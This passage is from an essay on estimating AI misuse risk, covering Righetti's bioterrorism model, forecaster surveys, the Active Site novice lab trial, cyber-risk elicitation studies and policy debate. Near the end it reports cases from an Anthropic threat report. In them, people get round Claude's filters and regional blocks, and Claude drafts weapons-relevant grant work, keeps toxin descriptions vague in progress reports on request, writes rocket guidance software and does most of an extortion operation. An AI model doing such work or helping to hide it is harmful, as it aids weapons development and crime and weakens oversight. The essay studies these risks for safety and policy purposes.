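| Chance of an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 |

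The number of deaths is just as uncertain as the share who would try, but it does not affect the probability of an epidemic.

Righetti estimated how many people would attempt bioterrorism by looking at similar events. He judged that about two science graduates in 30 years had sought biological agents and might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. That gives roughly 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Known plots to kill American presidents give about 0.1 per million. He used 0.03, which lies between the two, but the data don't show that assassination plots are a good guide to bioterrorism.

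Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. Terrorism comes in waves, so even a complete record of the past 30 years might not predict the next five.

If his rates applied to everyone in each group, two or three people in the world would start work on an epidemic virus each year and spend at least a month on it. Police and intelligence agencies can judge better than academics whether that is plausible.

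Willingness also accounts for much of the *increase* in risk. Righetti doubles it in the AI scenario for everyone except PhDs, assuming that more people will attempt something they expect to succeed at. Without that doubling, the rounded inputs give a risk of 0.8% instead of 1.4%, so nearly half of the rise from 0.17% comes from the assumption about willingness. If only the trial result changes, with 11% of science graduates succeeding instead of 1%, the risk is just under 0.6%.

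The doubling could be right if attackers gave up on biology because it was too hard, since making it easier should attract some of them. But it could also be too small, or unnecessary if most terrorists prefer bombs for reasons other than difficulty. Righetti's simulations show how much this assumption matters. The median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only science graduates' success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000.

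By contrast, the improvement in attack planning doesn't change any number in the table. Righetti thinks AI would make planning easier, but that this would be roughly offset because the additional people able to make a virus would be less capable on average than those who can do so today. That may be a fair guess, but it makes the model almost no help in judging how worrying a high score on a planning test is.

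The model is more informative about who poses the risk. With the rounded inputs, biology PhDs account for about 70% of today's risk, even though they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. In the AI scenario, their share of the risk falls to 18%, and science graduates account for 63%. A safeguard that stops beginners but not specialists would therefore prevent much of the added risk but little of the present risk.

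Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters) made their own estimates with the same model. Their medians were 0.1% today and 0.6% in the AI scenario. They had already read Righetti's draft and seen his numbers, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent estimates would have been. They also disagreed with each other so much that some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap. One reviewer declined to raise the willingness figures because doing so seemed "too speculative," and two others made the same objection.

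### The 2025 forecasts

Another approach is to skip the separate inputs and ask people directly how a test result would change the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters* (generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts). They estimated the chance that an attack or laboratory accident would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

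The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants didn't expect AI to match that team until after 2030, but within months the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already had.

A model passing the test doesn't mean that the experts' estimate of the risk is now 1.5%, because someone who expects AI to pass in the 2030s probably imagines that the model that passes will be far better at everything else too. When a much weaker model passes, it makes sense partly to raise the estimate of risk and partly to conclude that the test was easier, or less important, than it seemed. Forecasters appear to have reacted this way. After o3 had passed, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a different panel in connection with the Active Site trial,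 and the median estimate for a similar event was still 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

The experts underestimated the speed of progress, which matters for anyone who hoped to prepare after a warning. If people expect a model to cross a threshold in five years and one crosses it in a few months, they will have no time to get ready.

Their other answers raise doubts about how finely they could distinguish one capability from another. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That is slightly lower than the 1.5% for a high score on a question set, though making a virus is much closer to an attack. The experts may have thought a model as good as a team of virologists would mostly help skilled people, who worried them more. Or they may have answered a little over 1% for any alarming result.

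The survey's most encouraging result is that respondents expected precautions by governments and companies to remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk. If half of non-experts could make influenza, the median estimate was 1.25% without the precautions and 0.4% with them. With the precautions, companies that make DNA would have to screen customers and orders, models would be protected against being tricked into helping, and the leading models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download them.

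That last condition doesn't hold, since anyone can already download a model that outscores virologists on text-only questions. The 0.4% forecast therefore supports DNA screening and better safeguards, but it doesn't show that those two measures would be enough while capable models can still be downloaded.

Righetti notes that his baseline of 0.15% is close to the survey's 0.3%, but the two aren't independent because he used answers from the same survey to estimate several of his inputs. They also measure different things. The survey includes accidents, which should make its figure higher, and requires 100,000 deaths, which should make it lower.

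### The same method for malware

The method can be tried on network attacks, where more data exists. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, studied one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group creates malicious software and gets it running on the company's systems. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, security experts then estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI could solve.

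The experts' answers implied a 30% to 35% chance with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. But only seven experts finished the exercise, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The experts also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said this made them feel that each estimate should be higher than the last.

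The width of the 40% to 65% range is more interesting than its midpoint. The experts worked in two groups that saw the same tasks but reached different views. One task had taken the fastest human team about four hours. Three experts in one group estimated that criminals whose AI could solve it would succeed 55% to 60% of the time, while two in the other group estimated 33%. The first group argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a model this capable would help them a lot. The second group argued that benchmark tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real attacks involve many messy problems at once, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

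This is a small example of the dispute between pessimists and optimists. Both groups accepted the score, and more testing of the same kind wouldn't have settled their disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles like these won't help, and recommend uplift studies and tests that look more like real attacks.

A larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), followed in December with nine models of whole attacks, each covering the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. In seven of the nine, the AI of the time increased the expected damage. Nine security experts made estimates for one of these models. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. The other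 estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, which tended to predict less additional risk than the humans.

So it's uncertain how many people will attack in cybersecurity as well as in biology. But insurers, police and security companies see enough cyberattacks to find out within a year or two if an estimate was badly wrong.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics object that multiplying guesses produces another guess, and that a figure such as 1.0% looks more scientific than it is. Past estimates partly support this objection. Righetti's own review of earlier work cites Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. It also cites a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence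 of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that 170 superforecasters and specialists in a forecasting tournament also failed to agree on biological catastrophes, though it says the tournament's forecasts are probably the best available.

Nobody can check these risk estimates against events in a reasonable time, because a few years without an attack are weak evidence of the true risk. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of seven for a whole career and still keep a good reputation.

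Splitting a risk into steps can also bias the estimate. Suppose only 1% of graduates could make a virus. Those few would be unusually able and determined, so they would also be better than most graduates at avoiding the police. Using the average graduate's chance of success at every step would therefore make the total too low. Righetti warned his reviewers about this problem and adjusted for it by judgement, but one reviewer said the two success rates were "too intertwined" to separate.

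Defenders of the method reply that people who refuse to give numbers still have to decide. A company that releases a model without safeguards is acting as if the added risk were small, and writing down the inputs lets others see why it thinks so. Murray and colleagues make this case for their December models. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet, but argue that published numbers, unlike words such as "significant" and "moderate", let experts pinpoint where they disagree.

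Righetti's model supports this reply. A reader who thinks 1.0% is far too high can find the input responsible, change it and see how the estimate changes. If the disagreement is about how many people want to cause an epidemic, more virology benchmarks won't resolve it.

The comparison between the two scenarios is also more reliable than either probability. The same uncertain inputs affect both, so AI could make a clear difference even though their 90% ranges overlap. If everyone were ten times less willing to attack than Righetti thinks, both risks would be a tenth as large, and the risk with AI would still be about eight times the risk without it, using the rounded inputs. But if only PhDs were as willing as he thinks and everyone else were ten times less willing, the ratio would fall to about three.

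For many decisions, however, the ratio isn't enough. An eightfold increase probably justifies some expensive precautions if the risk starts at 0.17%, but it may not justify restricting useful research if the risk starts out negligible. Governments therefore need at least a rough estimate of the absolute risk, and it should be presented in a way that shows how rough it is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a proposal to sort risks into broad bands spanning orders of magnitude instead of giving precise probabilities. In those terms, Righetti's AI scenario moves the yearly risk from around one in a thousand to around one in a hundred.

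## What evidence could both sides accept?

Nobody can check a yearly risk of 0.15% or 1.0% against events, so optimists and pessimists need something they can observe sooner. *Bridging evidence* links test results to actual risk, and both camps agree in advance that it would change their estimates. A study that provides it has to specify its threat model, because results from novices are little guide to what trained virologists could do. It also has to measure something close to the harm, such as a finished virus or stolen money. Before the study begins, both camps have to write down how much each possible result would change their estimates.

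Without that last step, each side can explain away any result it dislikes. Writing the numbers down also exposes estimates that don't fit together. Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%. She thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a new trial will find a large benefit from AI, and says this would raise her estimate to 0.7%. Her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold afterwards. If $x$ is her estimate (in per cent) after any other result, then

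$$0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9x = 0.3,$$

which makes $x$ about 0.26%. If she also says that a disappointing result would teach her nothing, her answers contradict each other. A pessimist whom success would alarm has to find failure at least slightly reassuring, and an optimist who takes comfort from failures has to worry about a success.

### Scores that both sides expect

More high benchmark scores would give no reason to prefer either side's view, because both sides already expect them. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors. All five thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat experts on every capability benchmark that the leading developers were then citing. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this would make the underlying jobs easy to automate. The other three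 agree that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller.

The statement grew out of a two-day workshop where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. That is good for cooperation but discouraging for anyone who hopes events will soon prove one side right. The group said it was still working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

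Those futures differ mainly in how fast AI transforms the world and whether people keep control of it. Evidence that both sides could accept may be easier to find for misuse, because they can predict different outcomes for a trial that lasts eight weeks.

### A trial that 77 people predicted

The best existing example is the Active Site laboratory trial of novices. While it was running, Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The 77 respondents predicted what share of the novices would finish all three core tasks. They also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage, and said how different trial results would change that estimate.

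| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists presumably knew the work best but made the worst predictions, largely because they overestimated what novices could do even without AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The groups were small and the differences between them aren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill beats expertise.

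Three months after the first survey, the institute gave the panel the results and asked again. Of the 65 people who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together.

Nine people became more worried after a null result, which is odd. They may have been reacting to something else, since AI had three more months to improve and the panel had also seen one another's forecasts. Seeing those forecasts makes the narrower spread hard to interpret, because people often move towards a group's average even when the group has learned nothing. If the institute had shown half the panel only the trial results, it could have separated the effect of the evidence from the effect of seeing other people's forecasts.

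### Why the estimate of risk moved so little

A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is a cut of a third, and there are good reasons why it wasn't larger. The outbreak question includes attacks by governments and trained biologists, as well as laboratory accidents, most of which have nothing to do with whether novices can use a chatbot. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, biology PhDs account for about 70% of today's risk, so even proof that nobody else could make a virus would remove only the other 30%. The trial also tested models from 2025, while the question was about 2028.

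The panel's answers about future trials are harder to defend. Parry and colleagues asked the panel to estimate outbreak risk if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, or to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. But before the first trial, the median forecaster had expected 27% of novices to succeed with AI and put the risk at only 0.3%. Someone who thinks that 25% success implies a risk of 0.7% should have put the risk near 0.7% before that trial, then lowered it substantially on learning that the real figure was 5%.

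The inconsistency is partly excusable, because medians can hide individuals who were consistent, and because a jump from 5% to 25% within a year would be alarming partly for showing how fast models were improving. Still, many people seem to have judged each result by its distance from the last number they had heard. The institute could show forecasters where their answers conflict and ask which one they want to give up.

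The panel doesn't expect a fivefold uplift soon. After seeing the results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, so these predictions are worth testing.

### Do the forecasters represent the two camps?

Parry and colleagues chose people for their forecasting record or their knowledge of biology, and didn't try to recruit optimists and pessimists. Even so, a quarter of the panel initially put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

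Recruitment can still bias a panel. For its 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute drew its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of biological engineers, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most biologists. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical tournaments, where forecasts of little change are often right. Neither group was recruited for expertise in how technologies spread, although the optimists' main argument depends on that subject.

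Other surveys can give a very different impression. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. An expert could agree with that whether they think AI has raised the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.3% or from 1% to 10%. Without numerical estimates, nobody can tell whether these experts disagree with the forecasters.

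Forecasts published by named people from each camp would be better evidence for both sides than a panel's median forecast, because the median can move by a third even if no prominent optimist or pessimist has changed their mind.

### Repeating the laboratory trial

In his essay for METR, Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, and more often later. Developers would still use benchmarks for each release, and the trials would check whether the benchmark results were meaningful. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding a second model is fairly cheap. He thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such a trial. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could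 run them.

In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site commits to repeating the study and suggests extending the method to PhD students and to other skills, such as making chemicals. Keeping up with new models will be difficult. In the first trial, Active Site gave participants GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result describes a changing mixture of models.

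Frequent small trials are good at catching a sudden jump but poor at tracking slow growth, so the size of the trials matters as much as their frequency. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11%, the rate the panel expects by 2030. That is more than eight times as many as Active Site had. A rise to 25% would be much easier to detect, even with 77 people in each group.

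Pessimists could dismiss another null result because the models were out of date and paid volunteers don't practise like a determined attacker. Optimists could dismiss a positive result because the participants had a furnished laboratory, a harmless virus and no police to avoid. Both objections are reasonable, so each side should say before the trial how much it will discount the result because of these objections. A pessimist might agree to accept a null result for models up to six months old, and an optimist might say how large an uplift would matter despite the easier conditions.

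Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, which rules out downloadable models.

### Trials with trained biologists

Chan and colleagues think that people with university-level training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, and a laboratory trial could test this. But trained biologists vary far more in skill than novices do, so one group might by chance contain most of the best biologists.

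A *crossover trial* reduces this problem. Each biologist does two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, so the researchers compare every person with themselves. If the correlation between a person's results on the two tasks is $\rho$, a crossover trial needs only

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

times as many people as a trial with two separate groups. With a correlation of 0.7, it needs 30 biologists instead of 200. The drawback is that someone who uses AI first may learn something from it that helps with the second task too.

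Optimists could say that a virologist who works faster with AI could already do the work, and that the same finding would be good news for medicine. Pessimists could dismiss a null result because an ethics board would allow only safe, probably well-documented procedures, whereas their main worry about experts is that AI will help them make something new. An alarming result might also be too dangerous to publish in full. Sceptics would then have to trust a summary, unless the organisers let a few of them read the details under the same security rules.

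### Live defenders and field experiments

The next test for network attacks should have a security team defend the practice network. The team shouldn't know which week the attack will come, because people watch more closely when they expect one. Both camps could predict how often the model will reach its goal before the team stops it.

A few failed attacks wouldn't settle much. If a security team stopped 12 attacks out of 12, the true success rate against that team could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Pessimists could add that a criminal can try hundreds of companies and needs only one with a weak team. Optimists could dismiss a successful attack if the defenders had no AI of their own, so the testers should run the attacks against teams with and without AI.

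*Field experiments* run the test in ordinary life, as Velez and colleagues did with their covertly persuasive chatbot. A bank could study fraud this way by phoning its own staff in an executive's cloned voice, asking for an urgent payment, and counting how many call back on a known number. If other employees got the same request from a human mimic or by email, the bank could estimate how much the cloned voice adds, which it can't learn from official loss figures.

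Researchers have to hold back in these experiments, and pessimists can fairly say that a criminal would not. Optimists can answer that a later check, such as a second signature, might still have stopped an employee who fails the drill. Both sides would then be arguing about how far to adjust a real measurement, which is easier than arguing about a quiz score. But no ethics board would approve a biological version of these experiments.

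### Insurance and crime records

Insurance claims and crime reports record the harm itself. Insurers also have a reason to find out how a theft or break-in happened, since they lose money if they misjudge the risk.

Optimists can object that a claim mentioning AI doesn't show that the crime depended on it. Investigators could answer much of this objection by taking a random sample of claims and judging whether each crime would have worked without AI. If 10% of the crimes depended on AI, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within three percentage points of that figure, provided the investigators judged correctly. The sample would still miss unreported crimes, which would need a separate survey of the public.

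Pessimists can object that loss records arrive late and don't cover catastrophes that haven't happened. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence.

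### Five biology cases from Anthropic

Companies that run AI models can also see attempts at misuse that never lead to a recorded crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development:

- Researchers wanted help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, and the platform the researchers were using later began sending such requests to other companies' models.
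- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined this person to two weak ones, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help.
- A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It concerned how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system.
- A researcher with state support built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for optimising them, with new painkillers among the stated aims.
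- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and says the cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't investigate further.

Optimists can therefore reasonably say that the cases may show only ordinary science. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted by Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, said it was impossible to tell whether the work had any connection to a weapons programme. To judge a case, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institute's funding and other evidence that the country has such a programme. The diseases already circulate in parts of the world, and the US military also studies infections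 that threaten its troops. The researchers evaded Anthropic's regional blocks, which might indicate secrecy, but scientists in a blocked country may just want the best available tools.

Pessimists could dismiss a low number of cases because people who use downloadable models leave no records with a developer, and some of the platforms Anthropic caught had used a service that doesn't retain conversations. The five cases are also a selection, so they don't show how common such cases are. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. It said that most were ordinary civilian science, but didn't say how many worried it.

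The five cases also concern a different threat model from most of the tests. They involve working scientists, several with state support, while the novice trials and Righetti's estimate concern individuals or small groups without state support. Someone could fully accept all five cases and still have no reason to change their estimate of what a lone novice can do.

Some of Anthropic's other records are more useful because they include the result of an attempt. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software, test-fired a guided rocket, and came back within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. Extortionists who had broken into a software provider took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But Anthropic can't say how those attackers would have done without AI. Biology records would be more persuasive if every developer counted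 cases by the same definition, reported how much activity it had searched, and let an outside panel read the details.

### What to do before the evidence arrives

Much of this evidence will take years to collect, and people disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 colleagues argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies on AI only for risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard."

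Casper and colleagues reply that this standard favours evidence that is easy to measure or that companies choose to disclose. Lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down, so some evidence will never exist unless a law requires it. Casper and colleagues also note that industries have used the same argument to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 had industry ties that their article did not disclose.

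The tobacco comparison has limits. People can sincerely ask for better evidence. Casper and Bommasani, for example, had both co-written the review by Peppin and colleagues that found the research on AI and biological weapons too weak. AI companies have also published much of the alarming evidence themselves, whereas tobacco companies tried to cast doubt on evidence that their products were harmful.

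Casper and colleagues are more convincing when they separate two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. *Process* rules govern how developers carry out and report their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They concede that the paperwork is a burden, but reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts.

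By 2025 there was little disagreement left about process rules. Bommasani and many of the same colleagues recommended testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers, and they acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty. The joint statement in Asterisk supports independent audits, whistleblower protection and better technical expertise in government. But agreement among researchers doesn't make these measures law. Gounder reports that after Anthropic published its five cases, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security complained that no US government policy required developers to have their models evaluated for biological risks to national security.

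Substantive rules remain contested, especially limits on downloadable models, because a government that waits for proof can't undo a release. Bommasani's group suggests "if-then" rules, in which people who disagree about what the evidence will show agree in advance how to respond to a particular result. For example, both camps could agree that if a trial with several hundred people in each group finds that AI raises novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, developers will stop releasing downloadable models that capable until DNA suppliers screen every order. Pessimists who expect this result within a year would get a rule that would otherwise take years of argument, and optimists would give up little by agreeing because they doubt that any trial will find it.
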